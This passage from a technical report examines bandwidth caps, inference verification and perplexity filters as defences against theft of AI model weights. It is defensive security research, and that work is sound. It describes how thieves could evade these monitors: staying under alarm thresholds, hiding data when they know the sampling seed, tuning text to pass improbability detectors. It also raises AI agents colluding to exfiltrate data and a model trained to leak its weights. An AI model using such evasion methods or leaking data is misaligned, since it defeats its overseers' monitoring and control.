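Tenants may also misstate their needs. Liu and colleagues worried about tenants who ask for too little so that they seem to need extra capacity. QShare makes this less attractive by giving priority to tenants who pay for larger guarantees, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no work-conserving scheme can completely prevent tenants from gaining by lying. A thief would be more likely to ask for too much, well before the theft, so that a large transfer later looked normal. QShare would charge more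 for the larger guarantee, but someone stealing a valuable model might be willing to pay.

### Who counts as the tenant when agents do the sending?

Yang and colleagues' argument about flows also applies to agents. If every agent counts as a tenant with a guarantee of 1 Mbit/s, a customer who starts 5,000 agents is guaranteed 5 Gbit/s in total. Starting another agent may take a single command, so the customer can get more bandwidth by starting agents almost as easily as by opening connections.

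A better definition of a tenant is everything that one party can start, instruct or pay for. All 5,000 agents then share one allowance, as do any agents they start. Nested limits for individual agents can stop one runaway agent from using the whole allowance.

Providers usually have to treat each account as a separate party, although one party can hold several accounts. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* explains that quotas generally apply to a project, the unit customers use to group their resources. All the applications in a project share its quota, but using up one project's quota does not affect the others. A customer with ten projects can therefore have ten separate quotas. Providers could link accounts that share a payment method, an owner or a pattern of use, but a careful thief would try to avoid such links.

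Customer accounts are an even poorer guide when the AI model itself may be stealing the data. The same model may run as thousands of agents for hundreds of unrelated customers. If those agents cooperated to move data out, counting each customer's traffic separately would make one large transfer look like many small ones. To guard against this, an operator would also need to total the traffic from all agents that run the same model. An intruder who takes over other customers' machines creates a similar problem, and the site-wide cap is the fallback in both cases.

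### The limits that cloud providers publish

The three largest cloud providers publish limits on how fast a customer's virtual machine can send data, and these limits vary by machine type. The table gives examples for traffic to the Internet, based on AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*, Google Cloud's *Network bandwidth* and Microsoft's *Virtual machine network bandwidth*.

| Provider and machine | Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
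|---|---|---|
| AWS, fewer than 32 virtual processors | 5 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| AWS, m5.16xlarge (64 virtual processors) | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| Google Cloud, most machine types | 7 Gbit/s | 19 minutes |
| Google Cloud, with its "Tier_1" networking option | 25 Gbit/s | 5 minutes |
| Microsoft, example machine on its Azure cloud | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |

A thief would need several connections to reach some of these speeds. AWS generally limits a single flow to 5 Gbit/s, and Google Cloud caps most single flows to the Internet at 3 Gbit/s. Google Cloud also warns that its maximum rate for a machine "is not a guarantee", so these figures are upper limits with no guaranteed minimum.

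Some smaller AWS machines save up credits that let them exceed their baseline rate, typically for 5 to 60 minutes. Sending a terabyte at 5 Gbit/s takes 27 minutes, so one burst might be enough for the whole theft. A new machine starts with full credits, so a thief could also get another burst by launching a new one.

The providers mainly present these limits as a way to share equipment. Microsoft explains that virtual machines on the same hardware have to divide its network capacity fairly, and it counts all outbound traffic towards a machine's limit, wherever the traffic goes. Google Cloud says its quotas promote fairness and prevent services from being overloaded. One of these quotas is a rate cap, in megabits per second, on the combined Internet traffic of all the virtual machines that a project runs in one region. Google Cloud describes one bandwidth limit as protection for customers'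 machines, but that limit applies to inbound traffic.

Customers want higher limits, and providers advertise each increase as an improvement. AWS (2021) raised the Internet limit for its larger machines from 5 Gbit/s to half their total bandwidth. Kelkar (2023) wrote in *Announcing higher VM-to-internet throughput for several Compute Engine families* that Google Cloud's increase from 7 to 25 Gbit/s for some machines would let customers do the same work with fewer machines. In *Amazon EC2 now supports more bandwidth and jumbo frames to select destinations* (2025), AWS announced higher limits for traffic between regions and over Direct Connect, its private lines to customers' own sites. An operator who caps only Internet traffic could overlook these private lines.

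Providers already limit traffic to the Internet much more tightly than internal traffic. Google Cloud's A4 machines, which carry AI accelerators, can send up to 3,600 Gbit/s within a customer's private network but only 7 Gbit/s per network card to the Internet. A security cap could keep the two limits separate and set the Internet limit much lower.

Providers also charge for outbound data, but the price is too low to discourage a thief. For one type of Internet routing from North America or Europe, Microsoft charges nothing for the first 100 GB each month and $0.08 per GB for the next 10 TB. Sending out a terabyte of stolen weights would cost about $72, which the victim would owe if the thief had broken into the victim's account.

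## How low must a limit be to protect model weights?

A limit low enough to protect model weights may be too low for the output that customers and agents need. The first step is therefore to compare a model's size with the amount of output it produces.

### The argument from training costs

Ryan Greenblatt argued in the Redwood Research post of February 2024 that a developer's best model might not send out much more data over its lifetime than its own weights take up. He thought the basic idea of upload limits was already well known, but he worked through the numbers, and later research builds on his post.

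Greenblatt starts with how a developer divides its computing power between training a model and running it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word in his estimates. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for getting the most capable model from a given amount of training computation, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore need about 20 trillion tokens.

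Greenblatt estimated that a developer's best model would process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens once deployed as it did in training, and perhaps far fewer. A developer who expected much heavier use would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. Most tokens a model processes are input, such as prompts and documents, which don't have to leave the datacenter. He concluded that a model might write about as many tokens as it has parameters.

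Depending on how much a model is used, its lifetime output could be a few times the size of its weights or hundreds of times. The weights of the model with 1 trillion parameters take up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. If the model processes another 20 trillion tokens in service and writes a tenth of them, its lifetime output is 4 TB at two bytes per token. If it processes 100 times as many tokens and writes the same share, the output is 400 TB. Greenblatt claimed only that total output probably wouldn't exceed the model's size by more than a few factors of ten. Compressing the output could plausibly close a fourfold gap, but closing a 400-fold gap would be much harder.

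The argument is also weaker for a developer's cheaper models. Because a small model costs less to run, developers often train one on far more text than Chinchilla scaling suggests and then use it very heavily. Greenblatt gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as a probable example. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may help the defender because they tend to have more parameters in total.

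### The estimate for GPT-6

To see whether the idea could work at scale, Greenblatt made a rough estimate for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's compressed weights took up 1 TB and that each new generation would use 100 times as much training computation as the last. Under Chinchilla scaling, each generation would then have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, so GPT-6 would take up 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes.

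He then imagined that GPT-6 wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, which comes to 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. He optimistically assumed that the operator could compress this text to 0.1 bit per token before it left the datacenter:

8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bit per token = 8 × 10¹³ bits ≈ 10¹³ bytes

The books would take up about 10 TB, so a lifetime quota just large enough for them would let out at most a tenth of the model.

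Greenblatt checked the number of tokens against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them and output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would write about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months. This is a quarter of the figure for the books, which is close for such a rough estimate.

The result depends heavily on compression. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights, and at 2 bytes per token, 16 times as much. The estimate also leaves out improvements in training methods, which could let developers build an equally capable model with fewer parameters.

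Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that stealing the weights requires getting past the datacenter's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads and compressing output would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. A thief probably can't use most of the outgoing bits, so a limit can help even if total output is somewhat larger than the weights. He was very unsure about the ratio of total output to the size of the weights, and noted that AI developers have private data that would improve the estimate.

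### The ratio in 2025 and 2026

A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post about the research in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, collected some public information about model sizes. According to the commenter, Elon Musk gave a size of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and 6 trillion for Grok 5. At four to eight bits per parameter, these models would take up 1.5 to 6 TB. The commenter also noted that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 discusses securing "multi-terabyte model weights", and settled on a range of 1 to 10 TB. This is much closer to Greenblatt's figure for GPT-4 than to the 100 TB he assumed for GPT-6.

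Output is harder to estimate because companies generally publish totals that combine the tokens their models read with the tokens they write. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion a minute by March 2026. Neither figure appears to include ChatGPT. Alphabet reported 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all of Google's products in an investor presentation.

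The table converts these totals into output per datacenter, counting each token as two bytes. It uses the same commenter's guesses that a tenth of the tokens are output and that a large company runs its models in ten datacenters.

| Service | Tokens processed per day | Output per day, whole company | Output per day, each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB | 170 GB |
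| OpenAI's API, March 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 4.3 TB | 430 GB |
| All Google products, 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB | 2.1 TB |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If half the tokens were output, every output figure would be five times as high. Counting ordinary English text as uncompressed, at about four bytes per token, would double them. On the other hand, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort rather than real usage, so much of the text behind such totals may never reach a user.

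*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI's models write about 1 TB of text a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It assumes that half of these were output and that OpenAI's output was four times OpenRouter's. But the post converts 1 trillion tokens at two bytes each into 500 GB instead of 2 TB. Correcting this error raises the estimate to 4 TB a day for the whole company.

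A site that sends out between 400 GB and 2 TB a day would take roughly two days to a week to send as much data as a 3 TB model contains. At 1 TB a day, it would send 365 TB in a year, more than 100 times the size of the model. That ratio is within the few factors of ten that Greenblatt allowed, but a lifetime quota smaller than the weights would work only if the operator could compress its output more than a hundredfold.

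Theft is probably also getting easier, because output is growing faster than model size. Alphabet's monthly total grew more than 300-fold from 9.7 trillion tokens two years earlier, while the largest models seem to have grown only severalfold since GPT-4. Spreading the work across more datacenters lowers the output of each one, but it also creates more copies of the weights, and a thief who had broken into several sites could take a different piece from each.

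### Smaller models and add-ons

Greenblatt later found upload limits somewhat less compelling because of a trend toward smaller models, especially at OpenAI. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and the cost of that text gives developers a reason to keep the models small. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take 100 GB, which could leave the datacenter in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 TB a day.

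He thought the change mattered less than it seemed, because users usually don't need to see the intermediate steps, so those can stay inside the datacenter. He also thought that o1 and o3 probably used more computation than the original GPT-4 for each token they sent to users. Others thought the shrinkage was temporary and expected models to grow again from 2026. The multi-terabyte sizes above fit that expectation for the largest models, but developers still sell small ones. An operator that serves both needs a separate limit for each model, since a limit chosen for a 3 TB model would let someone steal a 100 GB model in a thirtieth of the time.

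A company may adapt a public model to its work by training a private LoRA, a set of extra weights that is smaller still. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a typical size of 10 to 200 MB. The paper also estimates, from a survey of about 20 of the author's colleagues in AI safety, that their use of models and coding agents sent out about 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. A limit that allowed this much traffic would let a thief take the LoRA in 20 minutes to seven hours, so even for a team of 20, the limit would be too high to protect it.

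### How long a hidden theft takes

So far, the thief has had the whole connection. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has to hide the stolen data in the model's answers to accounts that the thief controls. The theft then takes T days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits, before compression.
- c is the fraction of that size that remains after the thief compresses the weights. Sixteenfold compression means c = 1/16, so a lower c makes the theft faster.
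- E is the number of bits that the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts that the thief uses each day.
- s is the usable fraction, the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

As in the first section, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of discovery.

Brown and colleagues chose values for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 TB. They assumed that 100 million people use the service daily and that each receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. They also assumed that a thief could control up to 0.2 percent of the accounts, or 200,000, before the fraud became obvious. With a usable fraction of 10 percent, the thief could extract 600 MB of stolen data a day through these accounts.

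At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Brown and colleagues assumed 32-fold compression, which they describe as extreme, and which would shorten the theft to 188 days. With their assumed p of 0.1 percent, compression raises the chance of success from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If each user also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days.

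In this scenario, the thief's accounts get only 0.2 percent of the 3 TB that the 100 million users receive each day. Some thieves could reach much more of that traffic. An intruder who controls the servers might be able to hide data in answers to other people's accounts and collect it elsewhere on the network. This case can be modeled by replacing E × N with the site's daily egress multiplied by the share of traffic that the thief reaches.

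If a site sends out 1 TB a day, a thief who reaches 10 percent of the traffic and can use 10 percent of that steals 10 GB a day. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights takes 100 days and, at p = 1 percent, succeeds 37 percent of the time. But Brown and colleagues report that a thief could compress the weights 16-fold or more with little loss in the model's performance. Sixteenfold compression cuts the theft to about six days and raises its chance of success to 94 percent.

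### Whether the chance of detection stays constant

These probabilities are only as accurate as the value used for p, which nobody outside a company's security team can measure. For the thief's chance of success to fall below 10 percent, the theft has to last 45 days if p is 5 percent, 229 days if p is 1 percent, and more than six years if p is 0.1 percent.

The value of p probably also depends on what the thief does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for a busier thief being easier to detect. If sending data twice as fast doubles the daily chance of discovery, slowing the thief down barely changes the chance that the theft succeeds. In the example without compression, the thief needs 100 days at p = 1 percent and succeeds 37 percent of the time. At ten times the speed, the thief needs ten days at p = 10 percent and succeeds 35 percent of the time.

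A limit helps more if the time needed to detect a theft doesn't depend on how fast the data leaves, for example because staff review traffic logs once a day. A thief who can finish between two reviews will always succeed, but a limit that stretches the theft over 20 reviews gives staff 20 chances to notice it.

If an alarm responds only above some threshold, a thief can send slightly less than that amount every day. This makes p close to zero, so the formula gives a success rate close to 100 percent for a theft of any length.

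### Response time and useful life

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* divides thefts into three categories by speed. A fast theft ends before people can intervene, as when 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, which gives a response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

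These settings suggest that the limit must be low enough for T to exceed either the defender's response time or the useful life of the model. Response time runs from the start of the theft until staff have noticed it and cut it off.

The two parts of the criterion apply to different kinds of thief. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can use the entire connection and succeeds if the weights are out before anyone responds, so the defender should compare response time with the duration of a theft at full speed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part of the traffic. If monitoring might miss such a theft altogether, the theft has to take longer than the model's useful life. The table gives both durations for 1 TB of weights after sixteenfold compression, with the hidden thief using 1 percent of the traffic, as in the example above.

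| Daily limit | Average rate | Thief uses the whole connection | Thief hides in 1% of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 90 minutes | 6 days |
| 100 GB | 9.3 Mbit/s | 15 hours | 2 months |
| 10 GB | 0.93 Mbit/s | 6 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 GB | 93 kbit/s | 2 months | 17 years |

If the operator needs two days to notice an open theft and cut it off, the limit has to be below about 31 GB a day. If the weights stay valuable for a year and a hidden theft might go unnoticed, the limit has to be below about 17 GB a day. Both figures are proportional to the model's size, so a 3 TB model could have limits of about 94 and 51 GB a day. They fall if the thief can compress the weights further or use more of the traffic.

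The estimates above put a large site's text output at several hundred gigabytes to 2 TB a day. That is roughly 8 to 40 times the stricter limit for a 3 TB model. To close the gap, the operator would have to compress the output or reduce the fraction of it that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* takes the second approach and estimates that checking the model's answers could increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

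An operator that can check most of its traffic may need a very low limit only for the rest. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to flag outgoing text that looks unnatural. He calculated that even if 1 GB left unchecked each day, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. He noted that compression would shorten this. Sixteenfold compression would reduce it to 125 days, which is still long enough for an operator to investigate the unchecked traffic many times.

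### Would customers notice an outage?

The fastest thefts in the table assume the thief takes over the whole connection. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that this would make every customer's request fail, and that someone would surely notice if OpenAI's service went down for 24 hours. In the commenter's view, the important factors are how much spare capacity the limit leaves for traffic peaks and how long the thief can keep up an obvious attack.

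The post's author agreed that people would notice, and said that security staff could scale the estimate to the share of traffic they thought a thief could use. A thief who could use only 10 percent would need ten times as long. But the author still thought the worst case was worth calculating, because a limit on total data holds even if every other defence fails. Such a limit is also simple enough to verify, since it might need fewer than 200 lines of code or just be the capacity of a cable.

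Compression weakens the objection. The outage would last 24 hours if the thief sent 1 TB of uncompressed weights at 1 TB a day. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut it to 90 minutes, and engineers could spend that long looking for an ordinary fault before anyone suspected a theft.

Spare capacity may let the thief avoid causing an outage. A site that averages 1 TB a day might have a rate cap equivalent to 2 TB a day, so that customers don't suffer at busy times. When traffic is average, a thief could use the spare half of that capacity to send the 63 GB of compressed weights in about 90 minutes without delaying any requests. A daily quota closer to normal use would leave less room, but even a quota of 1.1 TB would leave 100 GB to spare on an average day, which is more than the weights need.

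## Can stolen data be carried inside permitted traffic?

A rate cap limits how many bits leave, but it doesn't control what they encode. An attacker who takes over the server that runs a model can slightly alter the model's answers to pass stolen data to an accomplice who appears to be an ordinary customer. Security researchers call this steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. It works because most answers could be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording can carry information.

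An operator cannot close this channel without shutting down the service, but it can reduce the fraction of traffic that can carry stolen data. Halving that fraction slows a hidden theft as much as halving the rate limit would, and it takes no capacity away from customers.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Inference verification does this by checking a model's answers against a trusted copy of the model. (Inference means running a trained model.) The 200-day estimate in the previous section is based on this method.

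Checking answers this way may sound impossible, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. But the randomness comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The sampler, the program that picks the token, draws a random number g for each one and picks the token with the highest total:

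ℓ + T × g

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers affect the choice of token. Anyone with the model, prompt, settings and seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked.

The operator logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server randomly selects some of these records, runs each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, and compares each token in the answer with the one the logged seed should produce. It computes each expected token from the preceding text the customer received, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons.

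Checking a finished answer is faster than writing it, because a model has to write one token at a time but can check all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speed advantage at three to five times in *DiFR*, a companion study on detecting faults in AI services.

The operator also needs to check only a small sample. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sends. The method's developers estimate that one verification processor would be enough for about 200,000 processors that answer customers. If a thief used only one answer in 100,000, the operator would need to sample about 460,000 for the same chance, but the thief would also steal much more slowly.

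### Why honest answers sometimes differ

A mismatch between the two servers' scores doesn't prove tampering. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

These differences matter only when two tokens nearly tie. A rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse the order of the top two tokens if their totals are 8.31 and 8.30, but not if they are 8.31 and 4.10. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three alternatives.

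The verifier therefore scores each token by how plausibly numerical noise could explain it. Let Δ be the gap between the total of the token that should have won and the total of the token the customer received. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write the score as

score = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the assumed size of the noise. A matching token has a gap of zero and gets the highest possible score, −0.69. With σ = 1 and a cutoff of −5, the verifier accepts tokens up to about 3.5 below the winner.

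### How the scores limit hidden data

A thief who wants to avoid suspicion can choose only among tokens that the verifier would accept. If k tokens are acceptable at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. One acceptable token carries nothing, and two carry one bit. For an answer of n tokens, the limit is

hidden bits ≤ log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, with two acceptable choices at 20 positions and only one everywhere else. It can hide at most 20 bits. If the thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of 200,000 at every position, an answer of the same length could carry about 17,600 bits. The 20-bit limit applies whatever encoding the thief uses, so defenders don't have to guess the hiding method.

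In tests on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 percent of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. The developers therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before the sampler added random numbers. If the rank cutoff is eight, a low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" when it ranks in the top eight and "dangerous" when it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry about three bits, far fewer than an arbitrary one.

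The developers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's theoretical capacity, while the verifier wrongly classed fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. At a site that sends 1 TB of text a day, at most 5 GB could be stolen data, so stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 200 days instead of one. Under a cap of 800 GB a day, the time would rise from 1.25 days to at least 250.

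The false-positive rate is based on little data. The test produced at most 250,000 tokens per model, so 0.01 percent is no more than 25 tokens.

The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that an unchecked thief could fill every answer with raw data, which would look like gibberish and be easy to spot. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief hiding data in normal-looking output could use 10 percent of it. Compared with that, a usable fraction of 0.5 percent slows the theft twentyfold. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would also shorten the 200 days to about 13.

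Even so, verification could allow a much higher cap. For example, a 3 TB model might stay valuable for a year, and a thief might be able to compress it 16-fold. With a usable fraction of 0.5 percent, a cap of about 100 GB a day would then protect the model even if the thief could tamper with every answer. If the thief could reach only a tenth of the answers, a cap of about 1 TB a day would suffice. That is within the rough range of 400 GB to 2 TB a day for a large site's text output, so a cap that customers could tolerate might also protect the weights.

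### A test against simulated thefts

The original method scores tokens, but operators must decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Warr and colleagues tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. Warr had helped develop the original method, so this was a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

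A simulation tested the policy on streams of 250 answers, with a thief who controls the server but doesn't know the seed. The policy missed every theft because the thief used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classes as suspicious at worst. It also raised an alarm on every honest stream because the streams are long. The 250 honest answers contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, depending on the model, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 5 to 11 tokens wrongly classed as dangerous.

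Their alternative accumulates evidence across answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of the mismatch rate in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 10 percent and λ is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. If honest traffic has a 10 percent mismatch rate, these effects balance on average, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If a thief causes mismatches at a higher rate, the evidence rises on average.

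The monitor does this for seven sizes of gap and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If honest traffic stays like the traffic used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. A software update or a change in what customers ask could break that condition, and the operator would then have to recalibrate.

The researchers also simulated a thief who knows the seed and can therefore limit deviations to places where harmless mismatches are common. The table shows their results and, for this second thief, includes only the fastest of three theft rates.

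| Model | Harmless mismatches, share of tokens | Thief without the seed: median answers before alarm | Thief with the seed: hidden bits per token | Thief with the seed: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

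The monitor caught the thief without the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms. Against the thief with the seed, it did well only on the two models with few harmless mismatches, and even there the thief could avoid detection by stealing data more slowly. On Qwen3-32B, cutting the theft rate to 0.010 bits per token reduced detection to 5.6 percent of streams.

Both of the noisier models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small numerical difference may send a token through different parts of the network. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design causes the extra noise.

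The undetected theft from Qwen3-30B-A3B is still slow. At two bytes per token, 1 TB of daily text is 500 billion tokens, and hiding 0.030 bits in each would leak 1.9 GB a day. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 17 months, or about a month if the data were compressed 16-fold first. Monitoring more than 250 answers might expose some of these thefts, but not one whose mismatches stay within the honest range.

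### What the operator has to get right

The results suggest keeping the seed away from the server that runs the model, for example in a separate, isolated sampler. An attacker who can choose the seed as well as read it can encode information in that choice, and the recomputed answer will still match perfectly.

Operators can also make the hidden data harder for the accomplice to read by not giving customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The simulated thefts relied on these probabilities, and some leading AI companies' interfaces don't supply them. An attacker could still use a slower code that needs only the text.

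The guarantee also requires a log that records what actually left the building and that the attacker can't alter. The attacker must be unable to predict which answers the verifier will select, or stolen data could be hidden in the others. The verification server needs its own protection because it also holds a copy of the model. It can work offline and send out little more than its verdicts, so the operator can cap its outgoing data very tightly.

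The two servers should also be as alike as possible. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their method could detect faults such as a wrong temperature setting. When they pooled honest results from different processors, their standard measure could no longer reliably detect the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect them. This matters because a careful theft would probably look more like a small fault than a large one.

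Special software can make a model's calculations repeat exactly on identical hardware, which would eliminate harmless mismatches. The developers of inference verification cite a slowdown of about 60 percent for current versions of this software. The operator would still need the log and the verification server to check whether anyone had changed the answers.

None of these tests used a model near the size of the largest commercial ones. Longer prompts, up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the original method slightly. Many services speed up their models by letting a smaller model propose tokens. Some versions of this technique accept any proposal that is likely enough, which could let a thief hide more data in the output.

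### Filters for improbable text

Karvonen proposed a simpler defence, a filter for unnatural-looking text. It uses a small language model to measure the text's perplexity, or how unexpected it is. If the small model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Random tokens would have a far higher perplexity.

The filter takes little compute and doesn't need seeds or logs. It can also tolerate many false alarms, because even 100 MB of flagged text a day would let a thief take out little data. The filter would stop a careless thief who sends raw data in place of answers.

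A more careful thief can hide much more data under a perplexity filter than under inference verification. Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely. The filter has to accept all ten, because an honest model might have produced any of them, so the thief can hide 3.3 bits in the choice. In inference verification, the verifier can use the seed to compute which token the model should have produced, so the thief usually can't hide anything in the choice.

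Karvonen and colleagues showed a related weakness in detectors based on average improbability. They ran a degraded version of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its text was, on average, as improbable as the normal model's. The detectors then did little better than chance, while the comparison using the seed remained accurate. The experiment did not test data theft, but a thief could tune text in the same way to pass such a detector.

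A commenter on Karvonen's post objected that any text predictable enough to pass the filter is also predictable enough to compress, so the operator could compress it and lower the cap, which would set a firm limit on the number of bits. Karvonen replied that an operator could both filter and compress, and that the filter works best when the attacker controls only some of the machines.

### What recomputation cannot check

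Inference verification works for a model's own text because a trusted copy of the model can recompute what the text should have been. Much of what an agent sends can't be checked this way. If an agent writes a command that uploads a file, for example, the verifier can confirm that the model wrote the command, but recomputing the model's text won't show whether the file contains program output, customer data or part of the weights. Logs have a similar problem because they record times, errors and other events that a second server cannot reproduce.

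An operator could check some uploads by repeating the agents' work, for example by rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the result with the uploaded file. This check requires the same inputs and software versions, and it fails for anything that depends on a live website or the time of day. For uploads that can't be checked this way, the operator has to assume that a thief could use most of the permitted bits to carry stolen data, and set a separate, lower cap.

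Recomputation also cannot detect leaks that come from the model's own behavior. If an agent opens a secret file and repeats the contents in its answer, the trusted copy, given the same prompt and file, will produce the same answer. The verifier would find a match, because nobody tampered with the server. The same is true if someone has trained the model to reveal its weights.

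## What can a rate limit not stop?

A rate limit cannot stop the theft of anything small enough to leave before defenders respond, including passwords, source code and most research documents. It also has little effect on an intruder who uses a model inside the datacenter, and none on an employee who carries a disk out of the building.

### From passwords to frontier weights

The table below lists what a thief might take from an AI company, ranked by size. The times assume a site-wide cap of 10 Mbit/s (108 GB a day) and a thief who uses the whole connection and compresses nothing. That cap is close to the limit that might protect a 3 TB model if the operator also checks the model's answers.

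Published accounts of thefts often count people or files instead of bytes, so some of the sizes in the table are assumptions. OpenAI gives two exact sizes in its technical report on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches by the number of customers affected. The largest breach of a mobile operator on the list, at Optus in 2022, exposed the addresses, driver's licences and passport numbers of 9.5 million people. Its size in the table is based on an assumed 1 kB per person.

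| What the thief takes | Size | Basis for the size | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | 10 kB | Assumed | 0.008 seconds |
| Research notes, 100,000 words | 600 kB | 6 bytes per word | 0.5 seconds |
| Private archive from Hugging Face | 16 MB | OpenAI | 13 seconds |
| Source code, 1 million lines | 40 MB | 40 bytes per line | 32 seconds |
| LoRA (add-on weights for a specialised model) | 200 MB | Top of the typical range | 2.7 minutes |
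| Private file from Hugging Face | 731 MB | OpenAI | 10 minutes |
| Records of 9.5 million customers | 9.5 GB | 1 kB per customer | 2.1 hours |
| Small model | 100 GB | Greenblatt's guess for o1-mini | 22 hours |
| Frontier model | 3 TB | Within the 1 to 10 TB range | 28 days |

A rate limit can't stop a transfer that finishes before anyone responds. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s, 4.5 GB could leave in that hour, and each of the first six items in the table is smaller than that.

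Customer records are a borderline case. The Optus records would take about two hours to send, but text compresses well, and many databases are smaller. Origin Energy, an electricity and gas company on the same list, lost data on about 900,000 customers. At 1 kB per customer, that data would take 12 minutes to send.

Compression also makes theft of the small model harder for a rate limit to prevent. If a thief can shrink weights sixteenfold, the 100 GB model takes 83 minutes to send out and the 3 TB model takes 1.7 days.

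A lower cap would not protect the smaller items. A large site that sends out 400 GB of text a day sends 731 MB about every two and a half minutes, so any cap that leaves room for this service also leaves room for a file of that size.

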